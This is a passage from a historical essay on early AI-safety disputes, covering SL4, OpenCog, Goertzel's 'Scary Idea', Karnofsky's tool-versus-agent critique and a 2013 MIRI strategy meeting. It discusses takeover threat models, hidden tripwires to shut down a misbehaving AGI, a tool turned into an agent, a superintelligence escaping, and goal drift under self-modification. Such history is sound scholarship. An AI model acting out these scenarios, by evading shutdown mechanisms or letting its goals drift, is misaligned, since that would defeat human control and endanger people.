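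By then they were mostly arguing about who had the right to an opinion. Loosemore listed psychologists with whom he had discussed such questions. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names, found no work by them on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed. This was an odd position for a man without a degree, but it was consistent with what he had told Loosemore in 2005, that anyone can rattle off the titles of obscure books and that it means more to answer when somebody else picks the question. Answering such questions is quite a good substitute for credentials. The commenter who later asked for a formal definition of "Friendly" had picked a question of this kind.

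The next day Loosemore (2006) reposted his argument from complex systems in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, with a postscript conceding that a full Bayesian AGI might not be Complex. He saw overwhelming signs that it would be, but said it would be extraordinarily interesting if he was wrong. Yudkowsky banned him from the list soon afterwards. Loosemore later said that shortly before the ban he had offered to let any outside expert judge the dispute. Yudkowsky's defenders said Loosemore had argued dishonestly, which he denied. One former reader of the list thought Yudkowsky was basically right but the ban was disproportionate, while another thought Yudkowsky had dismissed Loosemore as a troll to avoid answering him.

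The ban did not resolve the dispute about complex systems, and it made the complaint about correction harder to answer. A theorist who runs no experiments depends on critics to find his mistakes, and SL4 was one of the few places where critics knew his work well. Loosemore may have been an exasperating critic, but Yudkowsky, his main opponent, had the power to remove him.

### Whether builders predicted better

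Critics who demanded code usually assumed that building things improves a person's judgement about AI. If it does, people who had built things should have made better predictions than people who hadn't. A few participants made forecasts for specific dates.

| Forecaster | Year | Experience of building | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Design documents only | The Singularity by 2010, if work began soon | Missed |
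| Goertzel | 2006 | Webmind and Novamente | A positive Singularity in ten years, if people really tried | Missed |
| Legg | 2009 | Webmind, then a theoretical doctorate | Promising brain-like AGI projects by the early 2020s, and still no practical theory of Friendly AI | Right about the theory, too early about superintelligence |

Goertzel's forecast was the title of a talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". Like Yudkowsky's, it came with a condition, so he could say that people had not tried hard enough. But his case counts against the view that building teaches caution, because five years earlier he had watched a company fail after trying to build a thinking machine, and he still thought ten years might be enough. All three men's forecasts were for roughly 10 to 15 years ahead. Legg's has held up best, but either side could cite him because he had written both code and theory.

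Yudkowsky's record has had far more scrutiny. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) listed predictions he considered wrong or overconfident. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to threaten extinction soon and his own team to develop AGI before 2010. He had also been confident that AI progress would come in a sudden jump, in one place, without needing much computing power. The claim about computing power looks clearly wrong so far, while the claim about a sudden jump is harder to judge while AI is still developing. Garfinkel called the record fairly mixed at best and warned people not to give Yudkowsky's confident views undue weight.

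Critics can fairly hold the 2010 date against Yudkowsky, as someone who had never built an AI, but not against the theory-first view, which he had not yet adopted.

Yudkowsky's later record contains less to check. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo asked whether, around 2008 to 2015, he had predicted what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind?" and said that, on his model of the future, he was not supposed to know such things, apart from rare flashes of predictability. This position is consistent, since a geologist may be sure that a fault will eventually produce a large earthquake without being able to predict next year's tremors. But the geologist can cite earlier large earthquakes as evidence, whereas Yudkowsky had no earlier AGIs to cite. If a theory predicts little before the final event, outsiders have little reason to trust it until then,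 even if it is true.

In the same conversation, he conceded that the range from "village idiot" to Einstein, which he had expected AI to cross very quickly, was a little wider than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. He also credited Dario Amodei, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3, with something like an advance prediction of what the model could do.

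Amodei's prediction is probably the best evidence in this comparison that builders have better foresight. It may have come from better judgement, but people who build systems also see results before anyone else does. The same uncertainty applies to Paul Christiano, another researcher at OpenAI. Ngo remembered that Christiano had been optimistic about language models in the summer of 2018, but did not know how far the internal work on GPT-2 had got by then. Seeing results early is a real advantage of building, but it does not necessarily make anyone better at judging a machine unlike any that exists.

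Readers of Garfinkel's post disagreed about what Yudkowsky's mixed record implies. Ngo thought it a wild leap to conclude that Yudkowsky deserves no more weight than other intelligent people who had studied the subject. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually innovative thinker without having probabilities that others should adopt. That distinction fits the earlier argument with Goertzel over silent failure, to which Yudkowsky contributed the idea but no good estimate of its probability. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version of the post he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

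The three forecasts in the table can show almost nothing about builders in general. Suppose builders get 30% of such forecasts right and theorists 10%. If each side makes three independent forecasts, the chance that all six miss is $0.7^3 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.25$. If both sides are equally good, at 20%, the chance is $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$, so six misses would be almost equally likely either way. Detecting a difference of 30% against 10% with reasonable reliability would take about 60 independent forecasts from each side, and forecasts are not very independent when the people making them read one another's emails every week.

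## The Singularity Institute's coding project and the break with Goertzel

In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote of Goertzel's AGI project, "If Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die." Three years later the Singularity Institute was paying programmers to work on code that came from Novamente, and Goertzel held the title of director of research at the Institute. In 2010 Wei Dai quoted Yudkowsky's sentence and asked how the two sides had resolved their dispute, but they hadn't resolved it. Goertzel later recalled having much the same argument with Yudkowsky, Emerson, and Michael Vassar, who succeeded Emerson as head of the Institute, and neither side gave way.

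### What the Institute paid for

The coding project was OpenCog, an open-source version of some of Novamente's software. In January 2008, the Institute began funding one full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, according to *The Open Cognition Project*, a page on OpenCog's wiki. The Institute mainly contributed money, while Novamente contributed staff. Google paid eleven students to write code for OpenCog that summer, and about 30 people came to a developers' meeting in California in October.

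The dates of Goertzel's appointment are less exact. He became director of research while the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, places this in 2008. A university web page written between the AGI conferences of March 2008 and March 2009 gives him that title, as does a speaker page for a 2009 conference. Goertzel wrote that the Institute's relationship with OpenCog "diminished substantially" once Vassar took over from Emerson, and that "after a bit of delay" he gave up the title. By October 2010 he was only an adviser, though a LessWrong reader noticed that one page of the Institute's website still called him director of research.

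Goertzel's role was also narrower than his title suggested. He said he never directed any research at the Institute apart from OpenCog. Other people ran the rest, and occasional talk of working more closely together came to nothing. A later LessWrong comment, written from the Institute's side, said that he had never received a salary and had long opposed the Institute's ideas. It added that Emerson had once thought it would be good to fund one of his projects. When another reader found this hard to reconcile with Goertzel's title, the reply was that Emerson had made a mistake.

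OpenCog produced working software. It had a shared memory in which different AI methods could store and combine knowledge, a scheduler for running those methods, and a program for processing English sentences. A directory of machine-learning software, *Projects that are tagged with agi*, listed it as "pre-1.0" in January 2009. An undated online survey of such systems, *AGI*, describes it as an experimental platform that had "serious architectural failings" but did more things correctly than any other system its writer knew. The survey links to a demonstration of a virtual pet answering simple questions.

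In October 2010 Goertzel estimated that he and his colleagues had implemented about 40% of the full design. They had mostly chosen the parts that Novamente's commercial projects needed, and he warned that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's abilities. OpenCog's stated aims included tools and protocols for AGI safety, but the components listed on its wiki page were for storing knowledge, learning, reasoning and language.

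### Why a theory-first institute sponsored code

In January 2010 Yudkowsky complained in a comment that whenever the Institute did what it was supposed to do to become more credible, "nothing much changes". People had told him they would not support an organisation that developed no code, so the Institute sponsored OpenCog. They had objected that he lacked academic credentials, so the Institute made Professor Goertzel its director of research.

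This suggests that credibility was part of the motive, but Yudkowsky was writing afterwards and Emerson had made the decision. It is also only weak evidence that the critics were insincere. They wanted evidence that the people warning about AGI understood how to build it. The Institute's sponsorship of Goertzel would not have reassured them, because he had built the most but did not agree with the warning.

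It is hard to reconcile the grant with the sentence from 2005. Suppose the Institute gave OpenCog one chance in 10,000 of producing an AGI, and thought such an AGI would kill everyone nine times out of ten. With seven billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

$$10^{-4} \times 0.9 \times 7 \times 10^9 = 630{,}000.$$

If the Institute's money accounted for only a hundredth of that chance, the figure would still be 6,300. Emerson's 2004 promise not to start any dangerous project without a proof that it would do good should also have ruled out funding OpenCog. He may have thought OpenCog was too far from general intelligence for the promise to apply, or hoped that a sponsor could make the project safer. Goertzel remembered Emerson defending the Institute's view of the danger, so Emerson probably had not simply adopted Goertzel's view.

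The arrangement was a poor test of combining theory and building in one organisation, because the two groups hardly worked together. The theorists could have looked for dangerous features in OpenCog's design, and the programmers could have run experiments to check the theorists' claims, but Goertzel's account suggests that little, if any, of this happened. The episode therefore can't show whether joint research would have made an AGI safer. It is evidence that a shared budget and an impressive title are not enough to produce joint research, and that such an arrangement is fragile when it depends on one director's support.

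### Practical experiments after Goertzel

A former visiting fellow later wrote that, as far as they knew, the Institute had dropped Goertzel's projects when he left. The fellow also recalled hearing during the fellowship that the people by then in charge considered practical experimentation too unsafe, though this claim is secondhand. Goertzel gave a different reason for the end of the funding, saying that OpenCog no longer fell within the Institute's focus. But he too thought that fear of AGI explained why the Institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work in 2010.

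The fellow's comment started an argument about whether the experiments would have been useful anyway. One reader thought that improving practical AI would teach people almost nothing about Friendly AI, so its safety hardly mattered. Another answered that the ability to make such improvements would help even if the improvements themselves didn't, and that the best way to be sure of having that ability was to have used it at least once.

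They also argued by analogy with aeroplanes. One participant claimed that even before the Wright brothers flew, anyone could have said how to make an aeroplane safe, by using lots of cushions, two engines and spare parts for everything. Others replied that nobody would have predicted flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart, without flying something. The better argument for theory was that people already know a safe aeroplane is one in which nobody dies, whereas researchers on Friendly AI also have to work out what "safe" should mean. They would not learn that from a prototype, though they might learn about the equivalent of flutter.

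### The "Scary Idea"

The disagreement became much more public in October 2010, after Goertzel published a budget for building an AGI "toddler" that he could teach and study. He thought 33 people could probably do it in five years. At about $130,000 a year each, plus hardware and an office, the project would cost $5 million a year, or $25 million in total. He did not have the money. One reader was "quite glad" that he didn't, and several others wrote that creating an AGI without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everybody.

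On 29 October Goertzel replied with an essay about the view behind these comments, which he called the Singularity Institute's Scary Idea. It holds that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. Because he had found no clear argument for this, he put one together from what people at the Institute had told him:

1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
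2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI began with a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff would very probably produce one that does not respect humans' right to exist.

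Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered if great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. LessWrong readers pointed to psychopaths, who can be intelligent without much empathy. Goertzel doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed a great deal over history and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had very obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress until then. He had no strong opinion about how a takeoff would turn out if it started from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so.

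The first premise adds little to this argument because Goertzel did not plan to choose a mind at random. Yudkowsky's "critical string" had the same weakness in 2003. The Institute needed to show that a programmer trying to make a friendly AGI would probably fail.

Some LessWrong readers tried to supply this step. One thought Goertzel had misunderstood the claim about fragile values. In this reader's view, the main danger was that programmers would underestimate how complex human values are and install something simpler, not that an AGI would start with human values and then lose them. The flexibility of human values over history doesn't answer this concern, because everyone who changed their mind about slavery, for instance, already had a human brain.

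Another reader compared an AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in its untested parts. Programmers cannot test what an AGI will do once it no longer needs them, so they should expect a bug there. If they rely on the AGI to repair itself, it must agree with them about what counts as a bug. The reader mentioned a story about an AI ship whose creator says the goal is to reach the stars but sets a course for a planet. The ship treats the course as an error and corrects it.

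Goertzel still planned to teach an AGI its values, because he thought people understand values mostly through experience and empathy. A reader, Frank Adamek, replied that what you can teach a mind depends on the mind. For hundreds of years, parents taught their children not to have sex before marriage, and many did anyway, despite an inborn desire for approval. Tigers sometimes bite handlers who have cared for them for years. But children also learn a great deal from their parents, so it matters how childlike the AGI is, and Goertzel planned to give his a roughly human-like architecture.

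He also doubted that a provably safe AGI was possible. A proof about a computer in the real world depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. It also needs a precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn "safety" into one. He suspected, too, that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it required far too much computation to build. He considered GOLEM closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had published.

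One LessWrong reader mostly agreed with Goertzel about proofs but thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion. The reader argued that a complete proof would be so complicated that it was as likely to contain mistakes as the program itself, but that there were many options between building an AI in the hope that it works out and waiting for a formal proof. AI researchers at the time, the reader added, seemed to publish everything and take no precautions at all. It seems right that a perfect proof is impossible, and so unreasonable to demand, but that a builder can still do a lot of checking without one.

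Building AGI could be unsafe even if the Scary Idea is false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a friendly-looking AGI undergoes a hard takeoff, and a 50% chance that such a takeoff kills everyone. The total risk is 25%, which is too low to support the Scary Idea, but most people would not board an aeroplane with a 25% chance of crashing. Goertzel wrote that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely, but an unlikely outcome can still be an unacceptable risk.

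His second argument was that people also die while AGI is delayed. He parodied the comment about the Holocaust by saying that those who avoided creating beneficial AGI were killing his grandma. At the time, about 0.8% of the world's population died each year. If AGI would have prevented all those deaths, and only people already alive count, then a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.8 percentage points. That is quite a low threshold for safety research to meet. Goertzel could reply that delay also leaves people exposed to nanotechnology and engineered diseases without an AGI to help them, which raises the threshold by the yearly risk from those dangers.

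### Deciding what to do after the toddler

The essay proposed an updated version of Goertzel's 2004 plan. The early AGIs would now be artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers, and an "AGI Nanny" would replace the Singularity Steward. After studying the early systems, humanity would still decide together whether to go on, pause or build the Nanny.

If Goertzel was right that a hard takeoff requires an AGI that has already matched a highly intelligent person, a toddler-level AGI would be fairly safe to study. His critics would have to argue that a takeoff could begin much earlier, or that lessons from toddler-level AGIs would not apply to adult-level ones.

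The bigger problem with the plan is its last step, when humanity would meet to decide whether to pause. Goertzel hoped that the toddler would be an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration impressive enough to bring in money for OpenCog and many other AGI projects at the same time. The original Sputnik started a race, and if his demonstration worked as he hoped, several well-funded teams would be competing by the time of that meeting. He also wrote in the essay that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If so, the option to pause was never really available, and people would have to learn what they needed from the early systems while others were building the later ones.

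Goertzel worried less about the Scary Idea than about nasty people who would misuse early AGIs or hastily create a superhuman one that did harm of its own accord. A LessWrong reader asked whether the hasty scenario was really any different from the Scary Idea. The only difference is how careful the builders are, so Goertzel needed a way to tell a carefully built but unproven AGI from a carelessly built one, and he was counting on experiments to provide it.

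### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* with points of agreement, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. They then discussed the nature of rationality at length. The most useful part came in March, when Goertzel repeated that nobody at the Institute had written down an argument for the Scary Idea. Michael Anissimov, a staff member, had promised him a rigorous one after the 2010 essay but had not delivered it.

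Goertzel described how people usually responded when he asked them for the argument in person. In 2010, Anna Salamon told his class at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was building a random mind, and she then claimed only that there was at least some risk, so people should be very careful. Goertzel objected that she had replaced a confident prediction with a much weaker claim that he already accepted.

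Muehlhauser largely conceded the point. He said that people at the Institute commonly held the Scary Idea, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for the Scary Idea, or for whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it. So Goertzel had been right about the state of the literature, and had not simply read too little of LessWrong. This leaves open whether the idea is true, since people can be right about something before they can argue for it properly.

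They also disagreed more specifically about whether a superintelligence would keep its goals. Muehlhauser asked Goertzel to imagine one that wants to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it would keep this goal, much as Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the pill. Goertzel called the goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". He accepted that great intelligence could perhaps go with any goal in principle, but expected intelligence and goals to be closely connected in practice. He also doubted that a real AGI would follow its explicit goals so strictly, since that takes a lot of computation, and thought it would naturally drift away from some goals and toward others.

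If Goertzel was right about drift, an AGI that could drift away from Mickey Mouse might also drift away from the kindness its teachers had taught it. His plan needed the drift to favour goals that people like, and his only reason to expect this was an intuition about the universe that he admitted he could not yet make rigorous. When he gave calculating the digits of pi as another example of a goal too simple to hold a superintelligence's interest, a reader pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on pi.

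Another reader thought the Institute was making its job harder by defending a general thesis that intelligence and goals are independent. In this reader's view, the Institute only needed to say that nobody knew which goals a very powerful AI would have, so there was no reason to expect good ones by default. This more modest position is easier to defend, but it does not support "almost sure to destroy humanity", particularly against someone who intends to choose the AI's goals.

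By the end, Goertzel thought that both sides had intuitions much stronger than their arguments. The Institute could argue only that a superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone, and he could argue only that OpenCog might plausibly reach human-level intelligence and turn out benevolent. These claims are compatible, and most people could accept both.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Goertzel said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity. Yudkowsky believed that the person about to act had to know it was safe. Goertzel observed that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. He was right about how societies usually work, but they developed that habit with projects whose failure left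 people alive to try again.

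## Funders and machine-learning researchers question the strategy, 2011–2013

Goertzel could keep building AGI without the Singularity Institute's approval, but the Institute depended on donors, and in 2010 people who advised donors began to ask whether its plan made sense. That June, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. It still did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

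In February 2011 GiveWell asked the Institute's staff to describe all their work. The list began with Vassar's idea for a panel of respected experts to make sense of academic research on popular subjects such as nutrition. Donors worried about AI might well have wondered how such a panel would help.

### Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011

On 10 May 2011, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed the Institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped found Skype and who thought highly of the Institute's work. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later worked at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited account of the call, along with six weeks of emails.

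Karnofsky asked whether the Institute had produced any papers or tools that would help make AI safe. Tallinn thought its main contribution was pointing out the problem, but he wanted to see tools too, such as "tripwires" that would stay hidden from an AGI and shut it down if it misbehaved. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, or even before computers existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone in the double digits. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who would look for a cure even if the timing were bad.

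Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough to work on it. Tallinn had talked about defusing a bomb, and Amodei answered that the bomb might look quite different from what people expected, or that their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

Karnofsky also proposed a test of the team. If its members had unique insights into AGI, they should be able to produce something useful in a harmless area along the way, such as speech recognition or translation. This would bring in money and prestige and give them a hard goal to measure themselves against. Tallinn answered that nobody requires a cure for one disease to be useful elsewhere. Speaking as a programmer who had talked to the team, he vouched for its members' intelligence.

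Earlier critics had asked Yudkowsky for code. Karnofsky's version is fairer than most, because it could be met with a translation program, which can't destroy the world. A team could still be good at the theory of safety and unable to build one. But in 2013 Yudkowsky estimated that specifying what an AI should value was about 10% of the work on Friendly AI, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI well enough for those values to last. On that estimate, evidence that the team could build ordinary AI would have been quite relevant.

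### An AI that only makes suggestions

Most of the emails were about a kind of AI that Karnofsky modelled on Google Maps. The user states a goal, and the program finds the best action it can:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; U\bigl(\text{prediction}(a, D)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is a fixed set of data, $\text{prediction}(a, D)$ is the program's forecast of what will happen if somebody takes action $a$, and $U$ scores that outcome by how well it meets the user's goal. The program then displays $a^{*}$ with its likely consequences. If someone asks how to rid a district of malaria, they get a plan they can inspect, change or throw away. Another kind of program would do the same calculation and then carry out $a^{*}$ itself. Karnofsky later called the two kinds "tools" and "agents".

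Tallinn pointed out that someone could easily turn a tool into an agent. For example, they could write a short program that repeatedly asked the tool which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sent that data. A team competing with other teams would also be tempted to ask its tool how to improve the tool's own code. Karnofsky accepted that a tool could be enormously dangerous, but mainly because a greedy person, who would have no interest in a theory of Friendliness, might use it to take over the world.

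Tallinn eventually summarised Karnofsky's position as near-certainty that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view. He thought the most likely outcome was that people working with narrow AI would make the Institute's research obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

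Some invented numbers show how both men could have a point. If each of Tallinn's three conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, all three hold with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. Suppose there is also a 70% chance that narrow AI makes the research obsolete first. The chance that the research is still needed is then

$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.51) \approx 0.15.$$

Tallinn would think 15% was plenty when everyone's life was at stake. But a donor also has to ask whether this team's research would help in that 15% of cases, and the emails contain little evidence that it would beyond Tallinn's good opinion of the staff.

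### The essay of May 2012

A year later Karnofsky published a long assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Karnofsky (2012) said that GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the Institute, but that the arguments were his own. He thought giving the Institute money would probably do its mission more harm than good at that point, though he said it should have some funding. He also rejected the idea that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation, and noted that prominent people at the Institute rejected it too.

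Karnofsky's first objection was that the plan would probably fail even if the Institute carried it out. Suppose the Institute created an AGI with what it believed were Friendly goals, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute then switched it on. He quoted Wei Dai, who had observed that cryptographers often find mistakes in their security proofs, or in the definition of "secure" those proofs used. Cryptographers still made such mistakes after decades of refining their methods, and nobody could refine a proof of Friendliness by watching it fail. More generally, Karnofsky worried that complex plans usually go wrong without feedback.

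One of the theorists' own arguments supports this objection. Yudkowsky had argued that a builder can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone, and neither can a theorist whose proof contains such a mistake. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure. The objection has some force even if the figure is much lower, since a 30% chance of disaster would still be a good reason to look for a way to test the theory first.

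Karnofsky thought people could use a tool AGI to study Friendliness and to test goals before giving them to an agent, which might make all earlier research on Friendliness pointless. It bothered him that the Institute had published almost nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent.

Karnofsky also wrote that the Institute had, or used to have, several features he associated with ineffective organisations, and that he saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to the task they had set themselves. A LessWrong reader reposted this part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* so that it would get its own discussion. In it, Karnofsky warned that such judgements carried risks because they could seem personal, which GiveWell could normally avoid when assessing a charity.

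### The replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft and largely agreed. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing.

In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky accepted that tools and agents might differ somewhat in safety, but said that designing the mathematics correctly isn't much easier for a tool, even if it "sounds safer" in English. In a longer reply about how a tool would explain its plans, he wrote that a chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a search through billions of positions. An AGI would have to choose what to tell its users, so its designers would have to specify what makes an explanation good. They could tell it to give answers that come true, but a reader had suggested a case in which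 a sick person asks such a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and is told that death is certain and close. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and ends the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need much the same specialists as a safe agent. He also thought it unfair to blame the Institute for not discussing tools, since McCarthy, Minsky, and Russell and Norvig, who wrote the leading AI textbook, hadn't considered them an obvious solution either. Most software doesn't work by making suggestions; a car, for example, applies stability control without the driver's approval.

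He is right that an accurate answer can still be dangerous, and that a designer has to specify what "explain" means. But this doesn't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. The patient can ask a doctor for a second opinion, whereas an agent might act before anyone could ask for one. His reply is therefore much stronger against the charge that the Institute's skills would be useless for tools than against the suggestion that people should build tools first.

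Yudkowsky responded to the 90% figure by asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 able people would all miss something. He wrote that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so.

### What the Institute changed

The Institute had begun to reform before the essay appeared. An employee hired in December 2009 had consolidated its bank accounts, so that three or four people regularly checked them. Muehlhauser arrived in September 2011 and became executive director with no management experience. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said he could solve almost every problem by reading what experts advised, consulting someone who had solved it before, and doing what they said. He recommended *The Nonprofit Kit For Dummies*. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

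Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. The people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and donations kept it going until it found Muehlhauser.

These admissions made one reader wonder whether the Institute was also overlooking the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers, since it had missed management basics that anyone can find in a book. Another reader had watched several other charities take years to learn the same lessons and thought the Institute was fairly normal. Bad bookkeeping is weak evidence about someone's grasp of decision theory, but a habit of not asking experts could harm both management and research.

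The Institute, now called MIRI, made a larger change at the beginning of 2013, when it moved its main effort from strategy to technical research. Other groups had taken over some of its earlier work, such as teaching rationality. Muehlhauser gave several reasons for the move, including that technical work attracted more able people and more interest from universities. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the research. For instance, he expected to learn how much harder it would be to build a Friendly AI once people could build an AGI not "from a philosopher's chair, but from trying to build the systems". Goertzel had been making a similar argument for ten years.

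### Whether safety has to come first in the design

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky brought Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, to meet Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI had a bad strategy, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of the meeting.

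Muehlhauser compared Friendly AI to the software that flies an aircraft. Engineers who need guarantees about a program's behaviour choose a different architecture from engineers who just want it to work. He expected the quickest route to AGI to be a huge jumble of machine-learning and narrow AI programs, which would be the wrong architecture for safety. Yudkowsky thought that someone might be able to reuse individual pieces of such a system in a Friendly AI, but probably couldn't add Friendliness to the whole system afterwards.

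Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people have done, the later in a project someone can apply it. Building safety in from the beginning requires the least research, but developers must be persuaded to start over with a different design. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that people had almost no chance of solving it until they had better AI to help them. In his view, the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI".

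Yudkowsky worried about the early design because he thought an AI could correct false beliefs through observation but not faulty values, where "reality doesn't bite back". An AI that believes objects fall upwards will soon drop something and find out that it is wrong. But if a fault changes a tenth of its goals, nothing it observes will contradict the new ones, because observations show what is true and not what to want.

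Amodei suggested that many dangerous AIs might fail harmlessly first. An AI trained inside a computer game, for example, might have badly mistaken ideas about the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that, in a sense, this had been happening for the last sixty years, because AIs had understood the world too poorly to destroy it. But he added that while an AI has to work to be safe, working isn't enough to make it safe. If so, the protection would disappear as AIs came to understand the world better.

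Steinhardt agreed that somebody had to find a reliable way for an AI to work out what people want. He thought companies would have strong reasons to solve this before anyone built a superhuman AI, because they would want machines to pursue goals that are hard to write down. Programs could already infer from a person's driving how much the driver minded bumpy or slippery ground, though researchers had to tell them beforehand which ground was which. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he expected that to still be true in 30 years. Yudkowsky was much too pessimistic, since within four years Amodei and others were working on a version of it at OpenAI.

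### The perception system from Google

Amodei doubted that every part of an AI had to meet MIRI's standards, and gave an example. Suppose that in 10 or 20 years Google sells a visual system that is about as good as the human visual cortex and can guide a plane or a robot. Like a neural network, it has learned from large amounts of data, and nobody can say exactly how it classifies what it sees. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would use this system in a Friendly AI or already consider it unsafe.

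Yudkowsky said he was basically happy to include it as long as people understood the learning algorithm, even if they didn't understand everything it had learned. The system also had to supply beliefs about the world and not decide what to do.

A kitchen robot illustrates why these conditions matter. If its visual system mistakes a glass for a plastic cup, the robot drops it, and the sound of it smashing is evidence of the error. A similar system might decide which changes the robot should make to its own program. If that system approves a change that makes the robot care slightly less about people, the robot may not recognize the mistake, and it will use its altered goals to judge the next change.

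The transcript contains Yudkowsky's opinion of several other components:

| Component | His view of using it in a Friendly AI |
|---|---|
| A program that finds proofs, which the AI then checks | How it finds them doesn't matter, unless it is a hostile superintelligence that could escape |
| Learned rules for acting in the outside world | A little nervous, but basically fine with the algorithms of 2013 |
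| An algorithm for controlling movement, used to control the AI's own thinking | Considerably more nervous |
| A "boiling soup" of evolving programs that nobody understands | Much more nervous |
| Learned rules for rewriting the AI itself | Frightening, though perhaps usable after 50 more years of research |

He added that running the algorithms of 2013 on a computer the size of the moon would worry him much more.

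Yudkowsky and Amodei agreed about Amodei's example. Yudkowsky accepted learned components if their errors would show up as false predictions, but not if their errors could change what the AI was trying to do. Amodei agreed that errors in self-modification could alter an AI's purpose. But this distinction helps only builders who can keep the two kinds of component separate. A single network trained to see, plan and act may have no boundary between perception and decision-making.

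In the same conversation, Yudkowsky showed how far he was from current machine learning. He said neural networks were still around but had lost, and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky meant the older kind, whose admirers seemed to him to enjoy not understanding them, and he thought the newer kind was easier to interpret. Even so, he had misjudged where the field was going, which supports Karnofsky's advice that MIRI spend more time with people working in it.

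### What testing can guarantee

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said that he trusted them to mean what they said. If every trial is an independent draw from the same barrel, and 1,000 trials have gone well, he believed that the next had less than one chance in 1,000 of failing. This agrees with a standard formula. If all failure rates seem equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ trials without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is

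$$\frac{1}{n+2},$$

which for $n = 1{,}000$ is 1 in 1,002.

But he didn't think a superintelligence would come from the same barrel as the weaker AIs that people had tested. It would have options they never had, and it would be rewriting itself. Suppose there is a 20% chance that becoming superintelligent puts the AI in a situation unlike any of the tests, and a 50% chance that it fails there. The total risk is

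$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{1{,}002} + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.101.$$

A million successful tests would only lower this to about 0.100, because more tests of the same kind say nothing about the new situation.

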